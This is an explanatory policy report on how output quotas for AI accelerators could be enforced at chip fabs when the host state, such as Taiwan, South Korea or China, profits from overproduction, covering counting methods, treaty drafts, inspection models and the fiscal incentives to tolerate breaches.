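# Enforcing AI chip output quotas when the host state profits from overproduction

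## Output quotas for AI chips and who would enforce them

An output quota for AI chips limits the number of AI accelerators, or the amount of computing capacity, that a factory or country may produce in a given period. An AI accelerator is a chip package built mainly to train or run AI models, such as the graphics processors in large data centres. A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, and its host state is the government with legal authority over the site. No such quota existed as of December 2026. The idea appears in a handful of draft agreements and policy papers, mostly by researchers who want governments to be able to slow or stop the development of the most powerful AI systems. Training those systems takes tens of thousands of accelerators, which are much harder to copy than software, so the factories look like a good place to apply a limit.

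Once a quota is set, someone has to check that chip factories (fabs) keep to it. The host state is the obvious candidate, since it already licenses and taxes the fab and has the legal power to enter it. But a host state may gain from overproduction, meaning output above the quota, whether the fab declares it or hides it. Its national inspectorate, the agency that checks firms on its territory, would then be enforcing a limit that its government would rather the fab exceeded. The alternative is an international inspectorate, which answers jointly to the parties to an agreement and sends its own inspectors. Existing proposals mostly discuss this choice in passing.

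### What a fab makes and what a quota could count

A logic fab makes only part of an accelerator, the logic dies, which are small rectangles of circuitry that do the arithmetic and are printed onto wafers. Memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the logic dies. A packaging line then sets dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin silicon layer that wires them together. Leading accelerators use a packaging method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which belongs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

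Very few firms fabricate or package advanced AI chips or make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) they use. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), a data release from the research group Epoch AI, TSMC fabricates the logic wafers for the leading American designs and also does the packaging, while SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make the HBM. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced fabrication at about 90 percent. TSMC's share of the whole foundry business, which makes chips of every kind to other firms' designs, is lower, though it reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC third with 5.4 percent, according to a report on the same survey by 蘇 (2026), *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高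 市占72.5%稱王*.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counted fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Most companies that design and sell accelerators own no advanced fabs. Nvidia shipped 65.5 percent of the computing capacity covered in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* for the last quarter of 2025, ahead of Google, AMD, Amazon and China's Huawei. But a fab quota on Nvidia's products would bind TSMC, which makes them, and Taiwan would be mainly responsible for enforcing it. Taiwan's standing in any treaty is a separate problem.

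It is not fully settled what inspectors would count. Wafers are easy to count but are a poor proxy for accelerator output, because a leading-edge logic line also makes processors for phones and laptops. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest accelerator designers took only about 12 percent of advanced logic production in 2025. A fab with that mix could double its accelerator output without starting more wafers, by moving another 12 percent of its wafers from phone chips to accelerators. A wafer ceiling tight enough to prevent this would also restrict phone chip production.

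A wafer count also does not determine the number of working chips, because that depends on yield, the share of dies that work. Neither TSMC nor the designers disclose yield, so Epoch AI has to estimate it. If a fab declares a yield of 70 percent but achieves 80, it has one undeclared working die for every seven it reports, even though every wafer is accounted for.

Counts taken later in production measure AI chip output more accurately. The same four designers consumed over 90 percent of both CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, measured by value, so almost all the memory stacks or packaging wafers an inspector counts are for accelerators. A second advantage, which gets little attention in the proposals, is that South Korean memory makers and Taiwanese packaging lines answer to different governments, so inspectors can check the output records of one against the sales records of the other.

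Finished accelerators are easier to define than wafers in progress, but they differ enormously. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as its earlier H200. A quota by the piece rewards whoever makes each piece bigger. For that reason a quota might count computing capacity instead, and the usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia accelerator of 2022. One draft treaty defines it as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or alternatively as a "total processing performance" of 15,824, where

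total processing performance = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number).

The factor of two accounts for the two operations in each step, and 989 × 16 gives 15,824. Voronoi's chart uses the same unit but calculates it from 8-bit operations. A chip optimised for 8-bit work can score differently under the two methods, so an agreement would have to specify which one to use. It would also have to define the date of production, because logic dies leave the fab roughly 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before. A die made in October may therefore end up in an accelerator that counts toward the following year's quota.

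### What the proposals provide

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects AI far more capable than humans to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of AI training runs and gather most AI chips into monitored data centres. Article VI of the draft covers chip production. Under its seventh paragraph, the Executive Council, which would at first consist of those two countries, each with a veto, "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips".

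The paragraph allows a cap to be imposed later but contains no figure and no rule for dividing the total among countries or fabs. The cap's stated purpose is to stop a party from building so much production capacity that it could leave the agreement and develop superintelligence before others could react. The limit would allow ordinary replacement of ageing chips and modest growth.

The agreement covers monitoring in more detail. A Coalition Technical Body, its standing technical staff, would coordinate monitoring of every plant that makes or might make AI chips, from HBM and logic fabrication through testing and packaging to final assembly. Where monitoring is not feasible, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until the body declares itself satisfied. The monitoring methods are left to an annex that nobody has written. In the commentary on their draft, Scher and colleagues warn that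 a chip's function is hard to tell from its outward appearance, but they also write that accelerators are easy to distinguish from phone chips by their large HBM and specialised circuits. Both can be true at different stages of production, because the HBM is not attached until packaging.

The word "coordinate" also leaves open who would inspect the fabs. For large training runs, the draft requires inspectors representing the United States and China to be physically present and to approve in writing, but Article VI has no such clause for fabs.

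Scher and colleagues raise the problem of an unwilling host state, but in relation to data centres. Article V obliges each party to find the accelerators on its territory and consolidate them in declared facilities, with other parties monitoring the process. The notes to that article concede that this may not give enough assurance if a country "could purposefully undermine its own domestic centralization efforts". For further assurance, they look to intelligence gathering and challenge inspections, which are carried out at short notice when a breach is suspected. The notes on chip production do not include a similar caveat, although a government able to hide a data centre from its treaty partners could presumably help a fab to hide a production run.

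*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives national governments a much larger role. Countries or blocs would allocate production quotas to their own manufacturers, coordinated through an international agreement or an alliance of chip producers. Chipmakers would need a licence from a national regulator to produce above set thresholds. The regulators would ensure that firms report honestly, and suspend licences or levy fines when they do not. For verification, each fab would log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger, and national regulators "supported by international inspection teams" would compare the ledger with factory output and shipping data. The proposal's models include the US Drug Enforcement Administration's annual limits for controlled drugs and OPEC's coordination of oil output.

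Alongside the quotas, Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a global registry in which chipmakers would report production volumes, specifications and sales. They also proposed an oversight body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, or on its counterpart for chemical weapons. Inspectors from that body "or national regulators" could check the registry. They do not say which they would prefer, though the choice matters a great deal if the host state has something to hide.

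*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) tabulates the measures in eight proposals, one of which Koopmanschap co-wrote. It lists production caps in two of them, the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and the MIRI draft, and fab inspections in three others, by Scher and Thiergart, Wasil and colleagues, and Harack and colleagues. On this reading, no proposal combines a cap on chip output with fab inspections to enforce it.

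That overstates the gap. Al Ramiah and colleagues call for on-site inspections of fabs in their passage on tracking chipmaking tools and components, and for physical audits in their passage on quotas, so the missing dot looks like an oversight. The MIRI draft is credited with tracking production but not with inspecting fabs, although it is hard to see how anyone would monitor fabrication, testing and packaging without going inside. Both proposals with a cap provide for some kind of checking. The remaining gap, which is narrower and more relevant here, is that neither settles whose count prevails when the host state's figure and an outsider's differ.

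In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) suggest that fab inspections might verify, for example, that a plant makes no more than a maximum number of chips. They grade such inspections "medium" for technological readiness, meaning that putting them into practice would take significant effort. They grade verifiably shutting down a fab "high", because satellite images and electricity use would reveal whether it was running, and so they think rival states could easily verify a complete moratorium on new AI chips. A quota is harder to verify, because a fab running at its limit and a fab running a fifth above it both draw power around the clock. Telling them apart takes records, samples and people inside the plant. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is somewhat more optimistic, rating fab monitoring as deployable now and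 comprehensive production controls as a near-term prospect.

These are all judgements about technique. Koopmanschap and Barten say they left out legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions, which they allow may constrain enforcement before the technical limits do. They also did not model how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement, or ask who would run the regime. These omissions matter for their most hopeful finding. They expect control of new chip production to be technically sufficient, since so few plants exist that in the worst case production "can be halted". But only the host state can lawfully order a fab to stop. Outsiders can withhold lithography machines or impose sanctions, but these measures are slower and hurt the outsiders as well. Halting production as a last resort therefore depends on the host state's cooperation, which is in doubt if it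 profits from the extra chips.

### Four ways to inspect and three ways to fail

Even a host state with nothing to hide has to convince others. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, makes the point about existing chips: a state may track its own hardware honestly, and its rivals will still need a way to verify that it has. He accordingly describes a regime in which each state carries out the measures at home, subject to international verification. That formula covers arrangements that differ a good deal in what outsiders actually get to see:

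1. National inspection alone: the host state's inspectorate checks the fab and reports a figure. Other parties receive the figure and have no right to test it.
2. National inspection audited from outside: the national inspectorate still does the routine counting, but an external body examines its records, repeats some of its measurements and can challenge the result.
3. Direct international inspection: an international inspectorate sends its own staff into the fab and makes its own count, whatever the national agency reports.
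4. Inspection by rival states: officials of other parties, who work for their own governments, check the fab themselves.

The quota scheme of Al Ramiah and colleagues most closely resembles national inspection audited from outside, though "supported by" could mean anything from a full audit to technical advice. Their registry could also become purely national inspection if national regulators supplied all the inspectors. The MIRI draft falls between direct international inspection and inspection by rival states, because its technical body coordinates while the United States and China run parallel verification efforts.

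Inspection by rival states has a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scher and colleagues recount that American and Soviet inspectors could permanently monitor the gates of designated missile plants and weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile, but could not enter the plants. Gate checks suit missiles better than chips, because inspectors can learn little from a truck's weight about which processors it is carrying.

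National inspection might fail for three different reasons, and which arrangement is good enough depends on the reason. In a hypothetical case, a fab with a quota of 100,000 accelerators a quarter makes 115,000, and the national inspectorate reports 100,000.

In one version, the minister responsible has seen the true figure and tells the inspectorate to certify the declared one. This is complicity, which means that a state knowingly tolerates or assists a breach. The state would still be complicit if the minister gave no explicit order but read the true figure and let the report go out.

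Overproduction can also go unreported without any minister knowing, through regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the industry it regulates instead of the rule it enforces. Inspectors may have worked for the chipmaker and hope to do so again, and they may rely on its engineers to interpret the yield data. If the company then says that 15,000 units failed final testing, the inspectors accept the explanation and record it. This can happen without anyone taking a bribe or even feeling dishonest.

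In the last version, the inspectorate wants to enforce the quota but lacks the capacity. It has three engineers and no access to the packaging records, so it can't produce its own count and copies the company's total. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest international funding and technical support for tracking chips in countries with this kind of limited regulatory capacity. That support would help the three engineers but would do little about the minister.

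The boundaries between capture, complicity and incapacity shift over time. A government becomes complicit when it discovers that its inspectorate is captured and leaves it that way because the chipmaker is doing well. A complicit government also has every reason to claim that it can't enforce the quota, and it can make the claim true by keeping the inspectorate's budget small. Other countries see the same certificate for 100,000 accelerators in all three cases.

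Verification proposals differ in which of these failures they are designed to address. Scher and Thiergart plan for the worst case, a state that may spend billions of dollars to defeat the inspection system, and they want safeguards that raise the cost of a breach by orders of magnitude. National inspection alone offers no protection against such a state. The usefulness of an outside audit depends on the failure. An auditor who checks the fab's raw test logs can catch a captured inspectorate, and can often make up for a weak one, because in those cases the logs are probably still accurate. But a complicit government can have the logs falsified too.

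## What a host state gains when its chipmaker exceeds its quota

A government that leaves an understated production figure uncorrected gains money through tax, through dividends and share prices where it owns part of the firm, and in the United States through a levy on exports. It also gains jobs, growth, and the military and diplomatic advantage of having more accelerators or of being the country that others must buy them from, though these are harder to value in money. Since no quota exists yet, the available revenue figures come from lawful output. They show how much each government depends on its chipmakers, but estimating the value of a breach from them requires some arithmetic and a few assumptions.

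### Tax on profits and wages

TSMC contributes roughly 25 percent of Taiwan's total tax revenue, its chairman C.C. Wei told shareholders in June 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC chairman upbeat on growth outlook as stock surges over 150%* (2026). The company's corporate tax alone would be nearer 11 percent. TSMC made a net profit of NT$1.72 trillion in 2025, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's top 5,000 firms post record profit in 2025; TSMC most profitable* (2026). At Taiwan's 20 percent corporate rate, that implies a tax bill of about NT$430 billion (US$14 billion), and Taiwan collected roughly NT$3.8 trillion in taxes of all kinds in 2024. Wei may have included the tax that employees and shareholders pay. Or he may have meant 25 percent of corporate tax revenue, which would fit better because TSMC earned 30 percent of the combined net profit of Taiwan's 5,000 largest firms.

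Payroll tax is a smaller but not trivial gain. Taipei Times (2026) put TSMC's staff in Taiwan at 78,000 and their average bonus for 2025 at more than NT$2.64 million, or about NT$206 billion in total. A 20% tax on that would raise about NT$41 billion.

South Korea's finance ministry expects to collect 478.6 trillion won ($353 billion) in tax in 2026, up from 373.9 trillion in 2025, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026). The chip boom is driving the increase, with the combined operating profit of Samsung and SK Hynix estimated at 638 trillion won, seven times the 2025 level. Corporate tax accounts for only about half of the extra revenue, roughly 52 trillion won out of 105 trillion. The rest comes from income tax on bonuses and on a special Samsung dividend, value-added tax, and taxes on a very busy stock market. Some of that is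 unrelated to chips, but the breakdown suggests that counting corporate tax alone will understate what a boom is worth to a treasury.

The supplementary budget passed in April assumed 415.4 trillion won in tax revenue (Jun, 2026, *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion*), so the 2026 windfall over that budget is about 63 trillion won. For 2027, the ministry forecasts 216.7 trillion won from corporate tax, which would exceed income tax for the first time since 2012 (Park, 2026, *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027*). Park also notes that corporate tax receipts fell in a slump from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 62.5 trillion in 2024, which contributed heavily to the government's deficit.

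The host state collects tax on a chipmaker's extra profit months after the firm earns it. South Korean firms generally pay in March for the previous year and in August for the first half. Samsung and SK Hynix paid 11.2 trillion won in the first half of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix's corporate tax tops $8.1 bil. in H1* (2026). That was less than they had paid in the same months of 2019, although their operating profit for the half-year had reached 245 trillion won. Tax credits also reduce what the state collects. 吳 (2026), in *韓國27兆半導體稅務減免 引發成果分配與社會回報質疑*, reports that South Korea's credits for investment and research will come to 27 trillion won in 2027 across all industries, and that chip plants earn the highest rate, 20 percent of what a firm spends on them. Because these credits depend on spending, a firm that makes more chips on an existing line earns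 no new credit, and the state taxes the extra profit at closer to the full rate.

Taxing the profit on extra chips makes it harder for a government to plead ignorance of them. It can tax that profit only if the firm reports it, perhaps under another product line, and the tax office then has figures that the inspectorate could have compared with declared output. If the firm hides the profit as well as the chips, the treasury gets no corporate tax on them.

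### Shares, and the gain per chip

Taiwan's government also owns part of TSMC through its National Development Fund, which held 6.38 percent of the shares in December 2025, according to TSMC. The fund will receive NT$11.58 billion from a single quarterly dividend (Chang and Huang, 2026, *TSMC approves US$29.44 billion capital budget for expansion*). At that rate, it would receive about NT$46 billion (US$1.5 billion) a year.

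Tax and shareholding combine in a simple formula. Suppose the firm makes a profit of m, before tax, on one extra chip. The state taxes this at rate t and collects tm. The remaining (1 − t)m belongs to the shareholders, and a state that owns a fraction s of the shares has a claim on s(1 − t)m of it. Adding the two gives

direct fiscal gain per extra chip = [t + s(1 − t)] × m.

If the tax rate t is 20% and the state's shareholding s is 6%, both close to Taiwan's, and the pre-tax profit m is $5,000 per extra chip, the state gains $1,000 in tax and $240 as its share of the remaining $4,000. The total is $1,240 per chip, or $124 million on 100,000 extra chips.

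Only about $62 of the $240 would reach the government as cash dividends if TSMC paid out profits at the same rate as in the second quarter of 2026, when it paid NT$7.0 of the NT$27.25 it earned per share. The rest would stay in the company and support the share price. The formula leaves out payroll tax and the 21 percent that Taiwan withholds from dividends on TSMC's American-traded shares.

A gain of $124 million is not much for a government. The same formula applied to all of TSMC's 2025 profit gives Taiwan about $17 billion. The share price can matter far more than the tax on one batch of chips. The National Development Fund's holding was worth about NT$4 trillion (US$127 billion) at the June 2026 price of NT$2,425. A 1 percent fall would cost the fund $1.3 billion on paper, ten times the gain in the example. A finance ministry might therefore worry less about losing the tax on 100,000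 accelerators than about how investors would react if inspectors found them.

In August 2025, the US government acquired about a tenth of Intel, the only US-headquartered company that can make advanced chips, in return for $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) values the 433.3 million shares at about $61 billion at their peak on June 22, 2026, and about $24 billion on November 6. In July, President Trump said the government had made "60 or $70 billion in eight months". The gain was on paper and had shrunk to about $15.5 billion by November, but his remark suggests that a head of government can come to treat a chipmaker's share price as public income.

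Formally, the US government is a passive owner of Intel shares. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the government has no seat on Intel's board and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The analysis still identifies a potential conflict between the government's roles as investor in one company and as regulator of the industry, for example through export controls. Court documents described in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) give some support to this concern. According to the documents, a lawyer for the Commerce Department, which administers those controls, told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers.

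China's stake in SMIC, its leading chipmaker, is larger than either. The state-owned telecoms group Datang and the national chip investment fund together held roughly a fifth of SMIC in the mid-2020s. Government funds also invest directly in the subsidiary that runs SMIC's most advanced production. After a capital increase in 2020, national and Shanghai funds owned about 61 percent of that subsidiary and SMIC owned the rest, though later financing may have changed these shares. With those shares, the Chinese state would have a claim on nearly 70 percent of the after-tax profit from an extra advanced chip, so the tax rate would make little difference.

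### How the fab's host and the designer's host split the profit

The $5,000 profit in the example is high for a fab under present conditions. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the logic dies of Nvidia's B200 accelerator at $900 and the packaging at $1,100, against a reported selling price of $30,000 to $40,000. These estimates draw on analysts' figures and company disclosures. If they are close to what Nvidia pays, TSMC receives about $2,000 per B200 and cannot make $5,000 on it. If half of the $2,000 is profit, which is slightly below TSMC's company-wide pre-tax margin, then m is $1,000 and Taiwan gains $248 per chip.

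A quota would raise m, the chipmaker's profit per chip. When the quota keeps supply below demand, buyers bid up the price while the cost of making a chip stays the same. The resulting extra profit is called scarcity rent. Suppose the price of a B200 rises from $30,000 to $40,000, and TSMC charges $4,000 more for its work on each chip. Its profit per chip is then $5,000, as in the example. Profit per chip would also be high on chips made above the quota because TSMC has already paid for the machines, so an extra chip from an idle line costs only materials, power and labour. TSMC expects to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, and a tight quota would leave some of it idle.

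Whether TSMC could capture $4,000 of the increase depends on its contracts. A fab with a scarce production right could auction its capacity among chip designers, but if it has already agreed its prices, the designers would keep the rent. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), so much of the future supply may already be committed.

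Nvidia keeps most of the profit, and the United States taxes Nvidia. The table applies the formula to both firms. It uses the 20 percent tax rate and 6 percent stake for Taiwan, and the 21 percent federal corporate tax rate and no stake for the United States. All four rows are illustrative, and the American ones are probably somewhat high because companies often pay less than the statutory rate.

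| Who collects | Price of the accelerator | Firm's profit per extra chip | Government's gain per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, from TSMC | $30,000 | $1,000 | $248 |
| Taiwan, from TSMC | $40,000 | $5,000 | $1,240 |
| United States, from Nvidia | $30,000 | $23,600 | $4,956 |
| United States, from Nvidia | $40,000 | $29,600 | $6,216 |

The designer's host collects about twenty times as much as the fab's host at the lower price and five times as much at the higher one. Nvidia's accounts are consistent with this gap. It kept $65.3 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue as net income in the quarter to October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The gap makes enforcement harder because the United States, probably the country best placed to press Taiwan for honest inspection, would lose more revenue than Taiwan if the pressure worked.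 The American share may soon grow, since Trump has said publicly that he has considered taking a government stake in Nvidia. A 10 percent holding would raise the American gain at the lower price from $4,956 to about $6,800.

South Korea's position is between the two. Memory makes up about half the cost of a B200, about $3,200, so at the same profit margin a South Korean memory maker would earn more on each accelerator than TSMC does.

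The split also affects who has to know about a breach. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips to Nvidia's order and could not quietly sell an extra 100,000 of them to someone else. Overproduction would normally need the designer's cooperation, so there would be a second set of records in another government's jurisdiction. In China, however, SMIC makes chips that Huawei designs, so one government collects revenue from both firms and no foreign designer has records of the orders.

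### Levies on exports

The United States also takes a share of chip revenue before profit is calculated. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of certain chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. The rate is 25 percent for Nvidia's more powerful H200. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress in December 2026 that Trump first asked for 50 percent.

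A 25 percent levy on revenue brings the host government $7,500 on an accelerator that sells for $30,000 and costs $6,400 to make. Corporate tax on the remaining profit adds about $3,400, for a total of about $10,900, more than twice what corporate tax alone would raise.

So far the levy has applied to very few sales. The Commerce Department licensed the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese firms, and at an assumed $30,000 per chip the levy on them would yield $4.4 billion. But in July 2026 a senior Commerce official called actual shipments "trivial", according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports that these shipments made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter it reported in August, so the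 levy on them can hardly have exceeded $240 million. Nvidia's outlook for the following quarter assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips to China.

The levy matters more as a precedent. The US government had restricted these chips on national security grounds, then relaxed the restriction in return for a share of the proceeds. This is about the closest recorded case of a government trading away a limit on AI chips for income. But it did so openly, and Congress could publish the licences and question Huang about them. Overlooking a treaty breach would require concealment, so the levy is weak evidence that the same officials would overlook one.

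### Growth, jobs and strategic advantage

Governments also make plans that depend on chip output continuing to grow. South Korea intends to put 162.3 trillion won into a Future Response Fund (Financial News, *Cheong Wa Dae*, 2026). The fund is meant for large chip and AI projects, housing, and help with jobs and start-ups for people in their twenties and thirties (Connor, *South Korea plans future fund fueled by chip boom*, 2026). The chipmakers have promised to build outside the capital region to support the government's policy of balanced development. The Samsung and SK groups' chip units have pledged 4,755 trillion won, which is more than the country's annual GDP and must presumably cover many years (Nam, *Chipmakers face pressure to share ‘excess profits' despite investment pledge*, 2026). A minister who enforced a quota strictly would have to explain to voters in those regions why the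 new plants were running below capacity.

A state also gains diplomatic influence from being a supplier that nobody can replace. President Lee Jae Myung's chief of staff called the South Korean fund a cornerstone of his aim to make the country "irreplaceable". Taiwan is already closer to that position, and many Taiwanese see foreign dependence on its advanced chips as part of their protection against a Chinese attack. Supplying an ally with extra chips could earn a host state goodwill, a benefit that would not appear in its budget.

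A state can also keep the extra accelerators for its own military or AI developers, in which case the chips matter more to it than the tax revenue. At $30,000 each, 100,000 accelerators are worth $3 billion to ordinary buyers, about 24 times the fiscal gain in the earlier example. They would be worth more to a state whose rivals all kept to their quotas. Domestic use is likely to be China's main motive for exceeding its quota. BigGo Finance reports that Chinese officials at first blocked imports of the H200 and then allowed only small quantities, which is at least consistent with a government that cares more about building up its own suppliers than about getting the best chips quickly.

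### What the host puts at risk

The host has to weigh these gains against the safety the quota was meant to provide. If the quota's supporters are right about the danger from advanced AI, the host's population is safer when every fab keeps to the limit. But the host shares that safety with the rest of the world, while it keeps the revenue from overproduction for itself. An extra 100,000 accelerators might add only slightly to the danger, so long as nobody finds out. If other countries find out and abandon their own limits, the host loses the protection altogether. How much weight a cabinet gives that risk will depend on whether it believes in the danger.

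Reputation is a more familiar concern. If a government were caught certifying false production figures, other countries would be less willing to trust what it says about export controls or where its chips end up. The chipmaker could also lose the trust of its customers, which Wei named, along with technology, as the reason TSMC would stay ahead of its competitors.

The threat of losing access to foreign tools and customers is probably the strongest restraint on Taiwan and South Korea. Their most advanced fabs depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. ASML of the Netherlands is the only supplier, and the machines need spare parts and servicing for as long as they run. If sanctions cost TSMC a tenth of one year's profit, Taiwan's treasury and its development fund would together lose about $1.7 billion, nearly fourteen times the gain from the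 100,000 chips. However, the threat depends on others being willing to carry it out, and the United States, home to TSMC's biggest customers, would give up revenue of its own by doing so.

China has less to lose than Taiwan from being cut off from foreign chips and chipmaking equipment, because it is already under many of the restrictions that would deter Taiwan. ASML has never been allowed to sell it an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, and it already does without most of Nvidia's range. The threat of losing access still has some force because Chinese fabs use older foreign equipment that needs maintenance.

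## When a state is better off not enforcing

A government that cares only about its own gains and losses will tolerate overproduction when doing so pays. Let G be its gain from the extra chips, D the chance that outsiders detect the breach, and S the cost they then impose on the state. The expected cost of tolerating the breach is D × S, so a purely self-interested government lets it pass when

G > D × S.

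In the earlier example, 100,000 extra accelerators brought Taiwan's government $124 million through tax and its shareholding. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, S must exceed $1.24 billion to deter the government from allowing this. Sanctions that cost TSMC a tenth of a year's profit would be enough, since they would cost the state about $1.7 billion, for an expected cost of $170 million. But if ministers think outsiders who find the breach are only 50 percent likely to impose the sanctions, the expected cost falls to $85 million, and the state expects to gain by tolerating the breach.

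G can be much smaller or larger than $124 million. At a profit of $1,000 per chip, roughly TSMC's present margin on Nvidia's B200, G is only $24.8 million, and an S of $248 million is enough. Tightening the quota raises prices and therefore G, which makes the quota harder to enforce. G is also larger if ministers count the firm's whole profit as a national gain rather than only the part that reaches the treasury. In the example that profit is $500 million, so S would have to exceed $5 billion.

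The chance of detection matters as much as the penalty. If outsiders caught one breach in three instead of one in ten, any penalty S above $372 million would deter the state that stands to gain $124 million.

### Who pays a fine, and who receives it

Most regulation relies on fining the firm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual reasoning for a company that handles personal data. The company complies when k < ρ(F + L), where k is the cost of complying, F the fine, L the loss of reputation, and ρ the chance that a breach occurs and the regulator detects and punishes it. In the paper's example, complying costs 100 million rupees, and the fine and lost reputation total 3.5 billion, so the company complies whenever ρ is above 2.9 percent.

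A fine can deter a chipmaker in the same way. The 100,000 extra accelerators earn the firm $500 million before tax and $400 million after. If the national inspectorate catches four breaches out of five, a fine of just over $500 million means the firm should expect to lose money by overproducing, even if its reputation doesn't suffer.

But the host state collects that fine from its own firm. Suppose it fines the chipmaker $600 million. The treasury gains $600 million and the shareholders lose $600 million, so if the shareholders all live in the country, national income does not change. (A state that owns 6 percent of the firm bears $36 million of that loss through its own shares.) If some shareholders are foreign, their part of the fine is a real gain to the host. Even so, a government that wants money from its chipmaker can tax it instead. A fine reveals the breach to every other party to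 the treaty, and it discourages the production that brought in the $124 million.

The host also controls the chance of detecting a breach. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that detection capacity is the main limit on compliance with the law it studies, since the penalties are already large compared with the cost of complying. A host state could exploit this by enacting a $5 billion fine for exceeding the quota but giving its inspectorate so few staff that it catches one breach in fifty. The expected fine would be $100 million, against an after-tax profit of $400 million. The law would look severe to other governments but have almost no effect on the fab.

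A penalty changes the state's own calculation only if the money leaves the country or the state loses something else it values. An agreement could send fines to a fund for the other parties, or cut the host's next quota. If outsiders catch only one breach in ten and profit per chip stays the same, the quota cut would have to exceed ten chips for every extra chip they find.

### Lax enforcement as an export subsidy

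Governments have long helped their exporters at other countries' expense, and economists have a standard account of why this can benefit the exporting country. *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (Brander and Spencer 1984, published in a journal in 1985) models two firms in different countries that make identical products and sell all of them in a third country. Each firm chooses its output taking the other's as given. Before they choose, a government can announce a subsidy on each unit its firm exports.

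The subsidy lowers the home firm's costs and so commits it to producing more. The foreign firm expects a lower price and produces less. The world price falls but stays above the cost of production, and the home firm now has a larger share of the market, so its profit rises by more than the subsidy costs the taxpayer. At the best level of subsidy, the home firm produces as much as it would if it could commit to its output before its rival chose how much to produce.

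A made-up example shows the size of these effects. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 10 to make. The table gives each country's gain, which is its firm's profit minus any subsidy.

| Situation | Home output | Foreign output | Price | Home gain | Foreign gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidies | 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| Home country alone subsidises | 45 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 1,012.5 | 506 |
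| Both subsidise | 36 | 36 | 28 | 648 | 648 |
| Both keep to a quota of 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 |
| Home country alone exceeds the quota | 33.75 | 22.5 | 43.75 | 1,139 | 759 |

Each country does better by subsidising, whatever the other does, but if both do, they end up worse off than if neither had. Brander and Spencer conclude more generally that exporting countries gain by agreeing not to subsidise, but that each then has an incentive to cheat.

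The last two rows apply the reasoning to quotas. A quota of 22.5 each happens to maximise the two countries' joint profit, so both have a commercial reason to agree to it. But the home country can gain another 126.5, without paying a subsidy, if it stops enforcing the quota and lets its firm produce more. The foreign country then loses twice that amount.

Lax enforcement has an advantage over an ordinary subsidy because it needs no public money. Brander and Spencer caution that raising a dollar for subsidies may cost the economy more than a dollar, which weakens the case for subsidies, but this doesn't apply to a government that overlooks extra chips and collects tax on them. But a subsidy works partly by getting the foreign firm to cut back, and the firm can't respond to a breach it doesn't know about. Under a binding quota it probably wouldn't cut back anyway, since it could sell its full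 allowance at a good price. The host's gain then comes from selling extra chips for more than they cost to make.

Meyer (2018), in *Free Trade Fair Trade and Selective Enforcement*, gives some evidence that uneven enforcement works like a subsidy. In the energy and fisheries cases he collected, governments enforced trade law only against renewable energy and farmed fish, though fossil fuels and wild-caught fish benefited from the same allegedly unlawful conduct. Meyer calls this an implicit subsidy to the products left alone. His cases concern trade law, not a government inspecting its own country's factories, so they are better evidence that non-enforcement confers an advantage than that governments choose it for that reason.

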